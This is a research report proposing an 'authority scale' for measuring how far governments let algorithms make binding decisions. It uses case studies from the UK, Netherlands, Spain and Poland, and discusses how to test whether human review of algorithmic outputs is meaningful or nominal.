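# Measuring how far governments have delegated binding decisions to algorithms

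## What it means for a government to let an algorithm decide

Governments make enormous numbers of decisions about individual people and firms. A tax office sets an assessment, a student finance agency grants or refuses a loan, and a vehicle authority fines the owner of an uninsured car. For most of the history of public administration, an official read the file and decided. In many agencies, a computer program now handles a case from the application to the decision letter, and an official looks at it only if something is missing or the person complains. Other programs in the same agencies answer questions from the public, sort documents or flag files for inspectors to check, but an official still makes the decision. Both kinds of program are algorithms in the usual broad sense, sets of instructions that a computer follows to solve a problem or answer a question, so a count of government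 algorithms can include both.

A binding decision is a decision by a public body that changes someone's legal position. A fine creates a debt, a permit makes lawful what would otherwise be an offence, and a refused benefit leaves the applicant without the money. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act similarly defines a decision as a written decision by an administrative authority that contains a legal act under public law. This definition covers decisions made by an automated system as well as those made by a person (Verboeket and van den Brink, *Netherlands*, 2026). "Written" includes electronic messages, and in 2022 the District Court of Amsterdam treated a screenshot of a digital notification as a decision.

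A binding decision may not look like one. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* describes a hypothetical restaurant owner, modelled on a real Dutch case, who applies for pandemic aid on a government platform. A page tells her that she is ineligible, without giving reasons, and the platform does not let her correct or resubmit the form. When she asks the responsible office, she learns that the page was the formal refusal. By contrast, an automatic letter confirming receipt of an application is not a binding decision, because it does not grant or refuse anything.

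The term "delegated decision" here means a binding decision that takes effect without an official acting on the individual case. Officials still write the rules, maintain the software and answer for the results. (The next section divides the ground between no automation and full automation into six grades, the authority scale.)

### One loan application from start to end

The Advanced Learner Loan pays tuition fees for people in further education in England. The Student Loans Company's entry on the British government's website, *Advanced Learning Loans Assessment Rules* (September 2025), is detailed enough for a reader to trace an application from start to finish.

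The applicant applies online or on paper. Staff type the paper forms, which make up 9 to 10% of the total, into the system without making any judgement about the case. The software combines the form with course information from colleges and the Department for Education and, when needed, with identity and residence data from other parts of government. It then assesses the application immediately. The result includes the conditions the applicant does and does not meet, the loan amount and a status such as "approved", "ineligible" or "missing evidence".

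An official could read the file at this point and question anything odd before the applicant hears back, but in a typical case none does. If the applicant qualifies, the platform instructs other systems to set up payments to the college. If the applicant fails a condition, for instance by being over the age limit when the course starts, the software marks the application ineligible, again without anyone checking it. Staff step in when information or evidence is missing, or when the evidence does not meet the requirements, and they can then override the software.

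An applicant who thinks the result is wrong can appeal by post or email, explaining why and enclosing any supporting evidence. An appeals officer then manually reviews the original decision and the new material, which takes more than 40 days on average. The company rejects appeals that only disagree with government policy. For someone refused on age, the appeals officer may be the first official to consider the case, and does so only if the applicant appeals. The right of appeal does not change the classification, because the refusal has already taken effect.

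The system has handled an average of about 65,000 applications a year over 12 years. The company writes that the system automates "the majority of applications", which would mean more than 32,500 in an average year. The entry gives no more precise figure, and this rough minimum includes both approvals and refusals.

Lawyers more often use the speeding fine as their example. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, describes speed-camera fines as fully automated, with the machine handling the whole penalty process. In the Netherlands, however, an official acts on each case before the fine goes out. CJIB's *besluit n.a.v. WOO-verzoek van 20 oktober 2023* (2024), a letter in which the Dutch fine-collection agency answered a freedom-of-information request, explains that enforcement officers at the agency assess the photographs and establish the offence for fixed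 cameras and average-speed checks, while police officers do so for mobile radar. A glance at a photograph may still be only nominal review, meaning review by someone without the time, information or power to depart from the system's output.

Other Dutch traffic fines were issued without human review. The vehicle authority, RDW, compared its registers to find vehicles whose periodic inspection had lapsed, and a fine followed automatically. On paper, an official imposed it under the code 404040, but the same code appeared on tens of thousands of offences. In 2015 an appeal court objected that this process left no room to consider special circumstances. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in February 2016. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Kooiman (SP) aan de Minister* (2016), a set of written parliamentary questions, the minister replied that he saw no reason to change the policy.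 So under the same traffic penalties act, a fine for a lapsed inspection could count as decided by an algorithm while a fine for speeding did not. Neither the type of penalty nor the name on the form settles whether an algorithm decided, so anyone measuring delegation has to find out what happened between collecting the data and sending the fine.

### Uses that leave the decision with a person

Much government software makes no binding decisions. A chatbot that explains how to apply for a permit may give a wrong answer and waste someone's time or money, but it does not grant or refuse the permit. A program that summarises documents is a little closer to the decision, because an official may rely on its summary. This is advisory use, in which the system informs, scores or recommends and an official decides. Software of this general kind is common. In three Dutch surveys of government AI that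 Verboeket and van den Brink review, the most frequent category was processing and archiving information and removing personal data from documents.

Fraud scores cause more confusion because their consequences can be severe. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and from 2012 it used an algorithm to look for students who might be claiming it wrongly. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), the algorithm relied on risk indicators such as age and type of education, and DUO's investigators then decided whom to check. Almost 10,000 students were accused of fraud. The algorithm strongly influenced who came under suspicion, and it may well have done more harm than many systems that decide outright. It still counts as advisory, because an investigator had to act on the score before the student faced any consequence. Measuring the harm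 such systems do would require data beyond a measure of delegation.

In the remaining contrasting case, an algorithm makes a recommendation and an official signs the decision. In Conticelli's other hypothetical, a woman applies for a licence to run a newspaper kiosk. The local authority gets an AI program's opinion on the needs of the area and her qualifications, then makes the decision itself. Conticelli notes that the opinion could still influence the outcome, and the extent of that influence depends on whether officials ever go against it.

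An agency can automate one type of decision and involve staff in another. DUO's *Student finance and the student travel product*, a privacy notice for students, states that the decision whether to award student finance rests on automated processing. It also states that checks on a student's living situation always involve an employee, and that DUO now picks addresses for home visits at random. Whether DUO uses algorithms to decide therefore has to be answered separately for each type of decision.

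### Written rules and learned models

The loan software is a rule-based system, in which a program applies conditions that people wrote. It runs on an open-source engine called Drools, which compares the facts of an application with the conditions of the rules. When a rule's conditions hold, the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the facts and checks again, until no more rules apply. In a simplified example, an applicant who has proved three years' residence meets the residence condition. An applicant who meets the residence, age and course conditions is eligible, and the loan for an eligible applicant equals the tuition fee up to a maximum. Each rule is easy to read, though the company describes the whole set as "collectively complex". A refusal can in principle be traced to the condition that failed.

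Developers build a learned model by giving a program many old files and their outcomes, such as whether an inspection found fraud. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its scores fit those outcomes reasonably well. Nobody writes down the condition that produces a particular score, and in a large neural network it may be impossible to state that condition in terms an applicant could use.

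Most delegation so far appears to be rule-based. Verboeket and van den Brink report that Dutch authorities have used computers in their decision-making since the 1980s, and that rule-based decisions with no human in the loop occur mainly at agencies that must issue large numbers of decisions, such as the Tax Administration and DUO. In a 2018 survey they cite, 48% of the responding authorities used algorithms, but chiefly to flag raised risks, and many stressed that a civil servant always reviewed or investigated the result before a decision. Because the authorities were describing their own practices, their answers are better evidence of what the rules require than of what busy civil servants do.

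The pattern makes sense because much of the law on taxes, grants and fines already consists of conditions and amounts, which programmers can turn into code without training data. Legal limits reinforce it. Germany allows fully automated decisions only where the authority has no discretion. Dutch data protection law has a general exemption for automated decisions that do not involve profiling, provided the authority takes suitable safeguards, but a model that scores people on their personal characteristics is unlikely to qualify. Authorities also have to give reasons for their decisions, which is easier when a person was over an age limit than when a model gave them a score of 0.83.

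The evidence for this is mostly Dutch, and some of it is getting old. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) concluded that only relatively simple algorithms took automatic decisions in central government, but the auditors relied on lists that ministries drew up, and almost every ministry admitted that it had no complete overview of its algorithms. In 2024 the same auditors counted 433 AI systems, of which 120 were in use, mostly for work that does not directly affect citizens or businesses. Learned models could have taken over more binding decisions without this showing up in either study.

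A rule-based system does not always make the decision, either. DUO uses a decision tree to work out whether a student should pay the statutory tuition fee or the often higher fee set by the university. According to the Algorithm Register's *Indication type of tuition fees higher education*, the result is only an indication. The educational institution decides and may depart from it, and a student cannot lodge an objection with DUO because DUO has not made a decision. Researchers therefore have to record the type of technology separately from the authority given to it.

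An inventory of "AI in government" could leave out a system that refuses loans on its own, yet include a chatbot that makes no decisions. The Student Loans Company, for example, states that its rules engine "is not an AI tool".

### Why a forecaster needs a baseline

Smuha, in *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations*, writes that public administrations are outsourcing "ever more acts" to algorithmic systems. Ferrari Zumbini, surveying a range of legal systems, calls fully automated activity "an exceptional and limited case". The two may be counting different things. Suppose an agency makes 50 types of decision. It automates one type, which produces a million decisions a year, and officials handle the other 49, which produce a thousand each. Full automation is then exceptional as a share of decision types, at 2%, but accounts for about 95% of all decisions.

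Neither of two official Dutch figures gives the number of binding decisions that took effect without an official's involvement. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that 29 of the 86 algorithms on the ministries' lists used automated decision-making. It said these performed simple administrative tasks, such as sending letters of receipt, with no effect on private citizens. The court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) said that algorithms take "millions of decisions" every month. Both statements could be true if most of those millions were trivial, or if the earlier lists missed important systems. DUO's own account of how it awards student finance is hard to reconcile with "no effect on private citizens".

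A forecaster needs counts of the same decisions, defined in the same way, at two or more dates, with separate counts for written rules and learned models. Without them, the forecaster can't say much about claims that states are handing power to AI or that nothing has changed. A high share of automated decisions today might come from programs that agencies wrote decades ago, and a low share might follow rapid growth from a small base.

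No single source shows how far a government has delegated binding decisions to algorithms, but several show part of it. Agency statistics sometimes give the number of cases processed without an official. Algorithm registers, published lists of the systems public bodies use, can describe what each system does and where people are involved. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveys many governments using the same questions. Contracts and tenders identify the supplier and what the agency bought, while announcements describe what the agency hopes to do. Laws show where an agency may decide without an official, but not whether it does. Court cases and inquiries can establish how a particular system worked, usually after someone has complained about it. Audit offices can question ministries directly and examine their systems.

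## Grading how much authority a system has

When an agency says its software supports staff, the software may display files, or it may refuse applicants before anyone has read their applications. Researchers who want to compare registers, statistics and court judgments therefore need one set of grades and fixed rules for assigning them. The authority scale below is new and designed for these comparisons. It borrows from published typologies, but no government or statistical office uses it.

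| Grade | What the system does | Evidence a coder needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays no part in individual cases | A description that limits its use to planning, research or general office work |
| 1 | Supplies information about a case | A description of the information and of who uses it |
| 2 | Scores, ranks or recommends, and an official decides | A document that places an official's decision between the output and any legal effect |
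| 3 | Produces an output that takes effect unless an official steps in | A rule or work instruction that sends the case to an official and sets a time for stopping it |
| 4 | Decides favourable cases alone and passes the rest to officials | Proof of approvals without an official, and a statement that officials handle every refusal |
| 5 | Decides alone, refusals and penalties included | At least one documented route to a refusal or penalty without an official |

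Officials keep the decision at grades 0 to 2. Grades 3 to 5 make up the delegated decisions.

A system gets grade 3 only if an official receives the case and has a set period in which to block the result. The grade is deliberately narrow because almost every system has an off switch, and a manager could in theory stop any letter before it goes out. An appeal after the decision does not lower the grade.

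### Where the grades come from

Scales of this kind first described machines and their operators. Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people work with automation, proposed a scale of ten degrees in 1992. Parasuraman, Sheridan and a colleague later divided automated work into four functions: collecting information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In selecting a decision, a system could narrow the options for the operator, or execute a choice after a set time unless the operator objected.

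Røhl's *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration* (2022) drew on this work to classify decisions by public authorities into six types. In type A, civil servants have little more than a word processor. In type B, software gathers and presents data. In type C it also suggests the next procedural step, and in type D it suggests a decision. In types E and F, the software decides without a civil servant. The relation between input and output is fixed and explicit in type E, while in type F it is implicit and can keep changing as the system learns.

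The authority scale keeps Røhl's central idea of classifying systems by how people and software share the authority to decide. It records the technology in a separate field, so the difference between types E and F does not affect the grade. The top of the scale instead distinguishes systems that only approve from systems that also refuse. Røhl, who also publishes as Roehl, distinguishes decisions that benefit a person, such as childcare benefits, from decisions that restrict them, such as refused building permits (Roehl (2023), *Automated decision-making and good administration*). A system that can only approve may waste public money, but it cannot by itself turn down an eligible person.

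Most systems that suggest procedural steps fall into grade 1. Røhl describes DUBU, a Danish child protection system that leads caseworkers through the required steps without proposing a decision. A program that suggests an investigation because a person has a high risk score belongs in grade 2, even though opening an investigation is also a procedural step.

Røhl left out the arrangement in which an official can veto a decision within a time limit, having found no example of it in the literature on administrative decisions. The authority scale includes it as grade 3 so that researchers who repeat the measure over several years can record it if it appears. For now, few systems are likely to receive this grade.

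The remaining difference matters more for the totals. Røhl classifies what people do with a system, so a tool that suggests decisions moves from type D to type E if civil servants accept its suggestions without assessing them. That is sensible when someone has observed the office, but most coders will have only a register entry and perhaps a privacy notice, neither of which shows how carefully civil servants review cases. The authority scale keeps such a tool in grade 2, and the coder records nominal review in a separate field, using evidence such as override rates. As a result, a count of grades 3 to 5 understates the authority that software has in practice. Anyone publishing that count should report the number of grade 2 systems with nominal review alongside it.

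### Coding a system

Each grade covers one type of binding decision, at one public body, in one year, so a system that serves three types of decision gets three grades. Government inventories often use a looser unit. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office's instructions to federal agencies, defines a use case as a "specific scenario" in which AI advances an agency's work. One inventory row could therefore cover several types of decision or none, and coders have to split or merge rows before grading them.

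Decisions of the same type can be automated to different degrees. Røhl cites a study of Swedish driving licence permits in which staff handled 5% of cases manually and 41% with partial automation, while the system handled the other 54% by itself. Coders should record the share of cases at each grade where they can find it, and otherwise the highest grade that occurs in normal use. A system that refuses some applicants by itself and passes difficult cases to staff, as the English loan software does, gets grade 5. Approving only part of a claim counts as refusing the rest.

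Coders also need a rule for what "acting on the case" means. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied four areas of Danish administration and found that officials sometimes completed a step and then returned the case to the software. If the official only typed in a missing date, the software still made the decision. If the official judged something the outcome depended on, such as whether an illness prevented someone from working, the official acted on the case and the decision was not delegated.

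Case counts, work instructions, audit findings and court findings can support any grade. A register entry or privacy notice can support a grade if it states who does what, but an agency's own assurance that a human decides is weak evidence about the quality of the review. A contract or press release shows what an agency planned, so a system known only from those gets "unknown". Coders may also enter a range. For example, DUO's statement that automated processing decides student finance awards doesn't establish whether the software also refuses students, so it supports "4 or 5".

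Two coders grade every unit without seeing each other's answers. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, because two people who both choose "advisory" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of units on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. Suppose that, in a sample of 100 units, each coder puts 60 in grades 0 to 2, 15 in grades 3 to 5 and 25 under "unknown", and they agree on 78. Chance agreement is 0.60² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 0.445, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.445) / 0.555, or about 0.60. Researchers who code texts often treat about 0.67 as the minimum even for tentative conclusions, so these coders would have to revise their rules and try again on a fresh sample. They could start by examining their 22 disagreements. If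 16 were between "advisory" and "unknown", the coders probably differ over how much proof they require rather than over what counts as a decision. For the six separate grades, a weighted kappa is better because it penalises a disagreement between 1 and 5 more than one between 4 and 5.

After the calculation, the coders discuss their differences and a third person settles any that remain. Units coded "unknown" stay in the published results. If 15 of 100 units are delegated and 25 are unknown, the delegated share is between 15% and 40%. Dropping the unknowns would give 20%, which assumes that agencies with vague entries automate as much as agencies with clear ones.

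Four further fields go with each grade:

- **Technology:** rule-based, learned, both or unknown.
- **Legal discretion:** whether the law leaves the authority a choice once it knows the facts. Whether a statute permits automation is a separate matter.
- **Reversibility:** whether a later correction restores what the person lost. A student who wins a loan appeal after 40 days may already have missed the start of the course.
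- **Yearly volume:** the number of decisions, with the source and the system's status.

The Danish study shows how much a result can depend on the volume of decisions and on whether the systems are fully in operation. Roehl and Crompvoets report that software fully automated 70 to 80% of decisions on illness benefits (about 40,000 a year), farm subsidies (about 37,000) and property valuations (about 1.7 million), and none in a programme that helps people return to work after long illness (about 120,000). Weighted by volume, software made 66 to 75% of all these decisions, and nearly all of the automated ones were property valuations. However, the study lists the property and illness benefit systems as "under implementation". Without them, the share falls to 16 to 19%. A coder would need to check whether the 70 to 80% for those two systems described current practice or the planned design.

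### Three official tests of where advice ends

Legislators and officials in Europe, the United States and Canada have set different thresholds for when a system's output matters enough to regulate.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them "similarly significantly". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a literal reading that would exclude any decision signed by an official. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the weighting of its elements as a trade secret,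 and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

The court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, and concluded that a score on which the lender "draws strongly" "plays a determining role". The judges also worried that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because the company that knew how the score worked would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank that owed one would usually not have the information. A commentary by Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that a score is more clearly automated than it is a decision, and that the court settled the point by relying on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

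In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defined "high-impact" AI for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". The phrase "a principal basis" means the AI need not be the only reason for the decision. AI can also be high-impact when a human oversees it. Agencies that use high-impact AI must follow minimum risk management practices unless they obtain a waiver.

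Kupor (2026), the director of the federal personnel office, has since interpreted the test for hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. The memorandum argues that an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. The inquiry is "functional, not formal", so the AI remains a principal basis where officials merely ratify its output. This comes close to the SCHUFA reasoning. But each agency decides this for its own systems, and the memorandum encourages agencies to adopt more AI, so a "not high-impact" label is weak evidence that an official makes the decision.

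Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the lowest threshold. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), it covers systems "used to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". These include systems that make the final decision and systems that only give an officer a "score, summary or other information", according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Directive therefore covers grades 1 to 5, so a count of the systems under it would be a good measure of how widely software takes part in decisions, but not of how far those decisions have been delegated. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system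 goes into production, and the result determines which further requirements apply.

The three tests would classify DUO's fraud score differently, if all of them applied to it. Dutch ministers, following advice from the Dutch data protection authority, regard risk selection as outside Article 22 if it serves only to decide whether to look further and any consequence follows "meaningful" human intervention (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2025). They added that nobody has yet settled what makes intervention meaningful. On that reading, the score falls outside Article 22, provided the work of DUO's investigators counts as meaningful intervention. Under the American test, the decision to withdraw a grant might rest on what the investigators found, but the choice of whose home to visit rested largely on the score. A home visit affects privacy, one of the interests in OMB's definition,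 so the score would probably be high-impact. Canada's Directive would cover the score because an officer received it about a client.

The score is grade 2 on the authority scale. The dividing line on the scale is whether an official acted, because coders can often establish this from documents. Whether an official "draws strongly" on a score is a matter of degree, and judging it requires data on what officials do.

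### Grading register entries

Some entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register are easy to grade. BRUTUS, a traffic model that forecasts bicycle flows, plays no part in individual cases and gets grade 0. Software that makes a record of an objections committee's hearings gets grade 1 because the record concerns a particular person's case. The decision tree that the health inspectorate uses to help prioritise new care providers for follow-up gets grade 2. The register lists BRUTUS and the hearing software together under "other algorithms", so its categories do not show whether a system is used in individual cases.

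Two entries in the Algorithm Register describe cameras that read number plates at the edge of a restricted zone. An algorithm checks whether the vehicle may enter and, if not, sends a picture to an enforcement officer. The system is grade 2 for issuing fines. It also clears permitted vehicles without anyone looking, but this does not justify grade 4, because letting a permitted car pass changes nobody's legal position and so is not a binding decision. If the municipality removed the officer and the system sent fines directly, the grade would rise to 5.

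Utrecht's "limited automatic assessment" of residents' declarations that they have moved house is harder to grade. According to the listing, the municipality checks declarations against criteria it has set. The software might register every declaration that passes and send the others to staff, which would be grade 4, or it might only mark those declarations that pass for an official to approve, which would be grade 2. The listing doesn't specify which, so the right grade is "unknown", and the next step is to obtain the work instructions.

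In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess eligibility for welfare. They gave the city a fictitious name. Avola is a rule engine that applies the written conditions of welfare law. According to the city's register, it makes no decisions automatically, and the caseworker has the final say. That supports grade 2, with "rule-based" in the technology field.

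A participant from a civil society organisation questioned how free caseworkers were to depart from Avola's recommendation. Caseworkers might be short of time, and those who disagreed might have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. Agreeing with the software would then be less work. The city's own fundamental rights assessment gave no error rate, describing errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. These are good reasons to investigate, but they do not establish that review is nominal. The study's eight participants came from the municipality's governance and product staff, the ombudsman's office and civil society, and none was a frontline caseworker. The coder should enter grade 2, mark the quality of review as unknown and look for the override rate.

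### A private system with a state's permission

Suppose a state allows a company's AI system to prescribe medicines for a minor condition without a visit to a doctor. In the first stage, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out, while in the second the physician only reviews prescriptions afterwards.

A prescription has legal effect because it allows a pharmacist to hand over a drug that the patient could not otherwise buy. But here a company's system issues it, and officials made the state's own binding decision, which was to give the company permission. The prescriptions therefore do not belong in a count of decisions that government has delegated, where they would mix medical practice with benefits and fines. Because they still involve a transfer of authority, they belong on a separate list of cases in which a state permits a private system to do what the law normally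 reserves for a licensed person.

If a public clinic ran the same system, its grade would change between the two stages. In the first stage, a physician decides, so the grade would be 2. In the second, the prescription takes effect before the physician reviews it, so the grade would be at least 4, or 5 if the system could also turn patients away without a clinician. Because the software could be identical in both stages, a coder has to record the date each grade applies to as well as the system's name.

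## Checking whether the reviewing official really decides

Grade 2 on the authority scale covers both a caseworker who spends an hour on each file and one who approves forty files in a morning without opening them. The second caseworker's review is nominal, and the software decides in practice. To tell the two apart, a researcher can check how often officials depart from the software's output (the override rate), how many minutes they spend on each file, whether disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, and what they can see on their screens. Most published figures are override rates, which prove little on their own.

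### Why a low override rate proves little

An official who accepts 99% of a system's outputs may be approving them without checking, or the system may be right 99% of the time. In the invented example below, two offices each handle 1,000 cases. In each office, the system gets 50 cases wrong (5%) and the officials override 10 outputs (1%).

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 10 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
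| Correct outputs overridden | 0 of 950 | 9 of 950 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught | 20% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 58 |

The last row assumes that overriding a wrong output produces a correct decision and overriding a correct output produces a wrong one. Office B would have made only 50 wrong decisions with no reviewers at all. The general relation is:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

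Here e is the system's error rate, d is the share of its errors that officials catch, and f is the share of its correct outputs that they override. A researcher who knows the override rate and the error rate cannot work out d without also knowing f.

The override rate limits the share of errors that officials can have caught. If they override 10 outputs and the system made 50 errors, they caught at most 20% of the errors. But if the system is wrong in 5% of cases and officials override 5%, they may have caught every error or none. Officials reportedly accept about 95% of the results from the Spanish systems described below, but that figure alone doesn't show how many errors they catch.

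### Measuring the errors that officials catch

A better test measures d directly. An auditor can draw a random sample of outputs as they stood before any official saw them, ask specialists to work out the right answers without seeing the outputs, and check what officials did with the incorrect outputs. Appeals are a poor substitute. If an official has corrected a mistake, the applicant has nothing to appeal, so the appeal files contain mostly the errors that officials missed. Applicants also have little reason to appeal a mistaken approval.

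Random audits take a lot of work when errors are rare. With a 5% error rate, specialists would have to rework about 1,000 cases to find 50 errors. Planting errors takes less work. The auditor changes some outputs, such as turning a clear approval into a refusal, mixes them into the normal workload and stops any that get through before a letter goes out. If officials catch 10 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. That is imprecise, but it's enough to distinguish this office from one that catches most errors. The main weakness is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and officials may be more careful if they know about the test.

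Organisations that responded to a Dutch consultation on human review proposed a milder version that uses control questions and mixed results to prevent routine approval (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*).

### Time, effort and information

Where nobody has run such a test, working conditions provide some evidence. An official who closes 150 files in seven and a half hours has three minutes for each. If reading the evidence in a typical file takes ten minutes, the official cannot have checked most of them. An official with enough time may still not check the files. When times come from computer logs, the median is more reliable than the average, because a file left open over lunch can distort the average.

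Officials may also agree with an algorithm because disagreeing takes more effort. With the Dutch welfare tool Avola, for example, officials must give a written reason only when they disagree. These reasons are useful to auditors, so rather than drop the requirement, an agency could also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has drawn up the most detailed criteria among the sources here. It published a consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March, and the final guidance followed on 23 July, again in four parts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The draft covers these points:

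| Part | Points to examine |
|---|---|
| Human | Whether reviewers consider all relevant factors, have discretion and are competent |
| Technology and design | Excessive trust or distrust of the algorithm, the interface, the amount, context and order of data, routine |
| Process | Timing, workload, authority, support |
| Governance | Implementation, training, testing and monitoring |

The draft's first heading covers whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, whether they can correct or disregard its data, and how they can go against its output. In its example, an algorithm treats an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma. A person would quickly recognise the typing error, but only if the screen shows the amount as well as the warning. The AP warns that a decision may still count as "solely automated" if reviewers cannot consider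 anything beyond the algorithm's data.

In another example, an interviewer doubts a job applicant's leadership qualities, then learns that an algorithm has given the applicant a 9. The interviewer may defer to the score because a number is easier to defend than an impression. An official in that position might not disagree with the algorithm despite having the time and power to do so. The AP also warns that human reviewers have their own biases, and it describes its document as a tool, not a checklist.

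Coders should enter "nominal" only when working conditions ruled out a real check, or when officials missed most of the errors in a proper test. If the only evidence is a low override rate, they should enter "unknown". The combined estimate later in this report uses nominal review only for its upper bound.

### Job seekers in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Frontline staff interviewed each person at a computer, according to GISWatch, a civil society publication on digital rights. The program scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's profile and therefore what help they could apply for. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that the questions looked open but had fixed answers. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work, for instance, had 22 possible answers. The program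 put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

An override rate would be hard to interpret here. A clerk who thought a profile was wrong could have chosen a different answer from the list to get another profile, without an override appearing in the data. Clerks and the program would also often agree by chance. A clerk who assigned everyone to profile II without looking would match the program in about two-thirds of cases, so researchers would need to correct for chance, as they do for coders.

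*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) uses a mixed-methods study of this Polish program to examine what shapes frontline oversight. Earlier research focused on the mental limits that lead people to rely too much on automated systems. The study found that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology itself also influence oversight, which is a good reason to collect work instructions and staffing figures along with override rates. A coder would also need to know whether a clerk had to confirm the profile before it took effect. If so, the program belongs in grade 2; otherwise it belongs in grade 5, because the profile limited what people could apply for.

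### Two Spanish risk tools

When a woman in Spain reports abuse by a partner or former partner, police ask her a series of questions and enter the answers into VioGén, a program that scores her risk of further violence. An officer then chooses protection measures linked to the score, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Officers can raise the score, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports about the same figure from Spanish officials. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, repeats the 95% figure and concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm".

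All three measurements may come from the 2014 study, and the figure predates the overhaul of the program that the government announced in January 2025, which The New York Times covered in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). In a text reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Eticas reports that officers raise the risk in 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. The link to workload is more useful for detecting nominal review. If this is right, workload affects the outcome, although a woman's danger does not depend on how busy the police are. The Interior Ministry, which had refused Eticas access to its databases, dismissed the audit because it drew on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007 (elDiario.es reported the exchange). The objection is fair for anything Eticas inferred from the interviews, but it does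 not apply to the 2014 figure.

The outcome data are alarming but hard to use as a test of the officers. According to the ministry, about 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% of those with a "low" score reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the victims had a negligible or low score. Neither figure is an error rate, because some women at low risk will come to harm even if the score was reasonable, and if most women in the system have low scores, many of the victims will too. In a proper test, specialists would reassess a sample of low-scored cases without seeing the score, and researchers would then count how often the officers had raised the score where the specialists would have.

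Catalonia's RisCanvi estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and staff use it when they consider parole and short leave. Professionals enter the results of interviews, the program produces a low, medium or high risk level, and about a hundred "validators" check it. A Catalan official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators agree with the program in 95% of cases, "if not more" (AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). This figure covers only the risk level. Other professionals decide on parole, and they might depart from the program more or less often.

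Whether so much agreement is justified depends partly on how accurate the program is. An official report from 2014 gave it a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. By the usual definitions, it rated 77% of those who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures are consistent if about 11% of prisoners reoffended. Out of 1,000 prisoners, 110 would reoffend, and the program would flag about 85 of them, along with about 383 who would not reoffend. Not all of those 383 flags are mistakes that a validator should have caught, because a person can present a real risk and still not reoffend.

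More recently, government sources told the Catalan newspaper Ara that the program's success rate is between 75% and 80% (*Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*). If that means the share of risk levels it gets right, validators who caught every mistake would disagree with it in at least 20% of cases, four times as often as they reportedly do. However, Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts, so much of the agreement could be sensible. He also finds that it tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If officials are stricter when they judge alone but agree with the program 95% of the time, they are probably giving its answer some weight. This evidence is only suggestive, because the leniency finding and the 95% agreement rate may come from different groups of officials and different versions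 of the tool.

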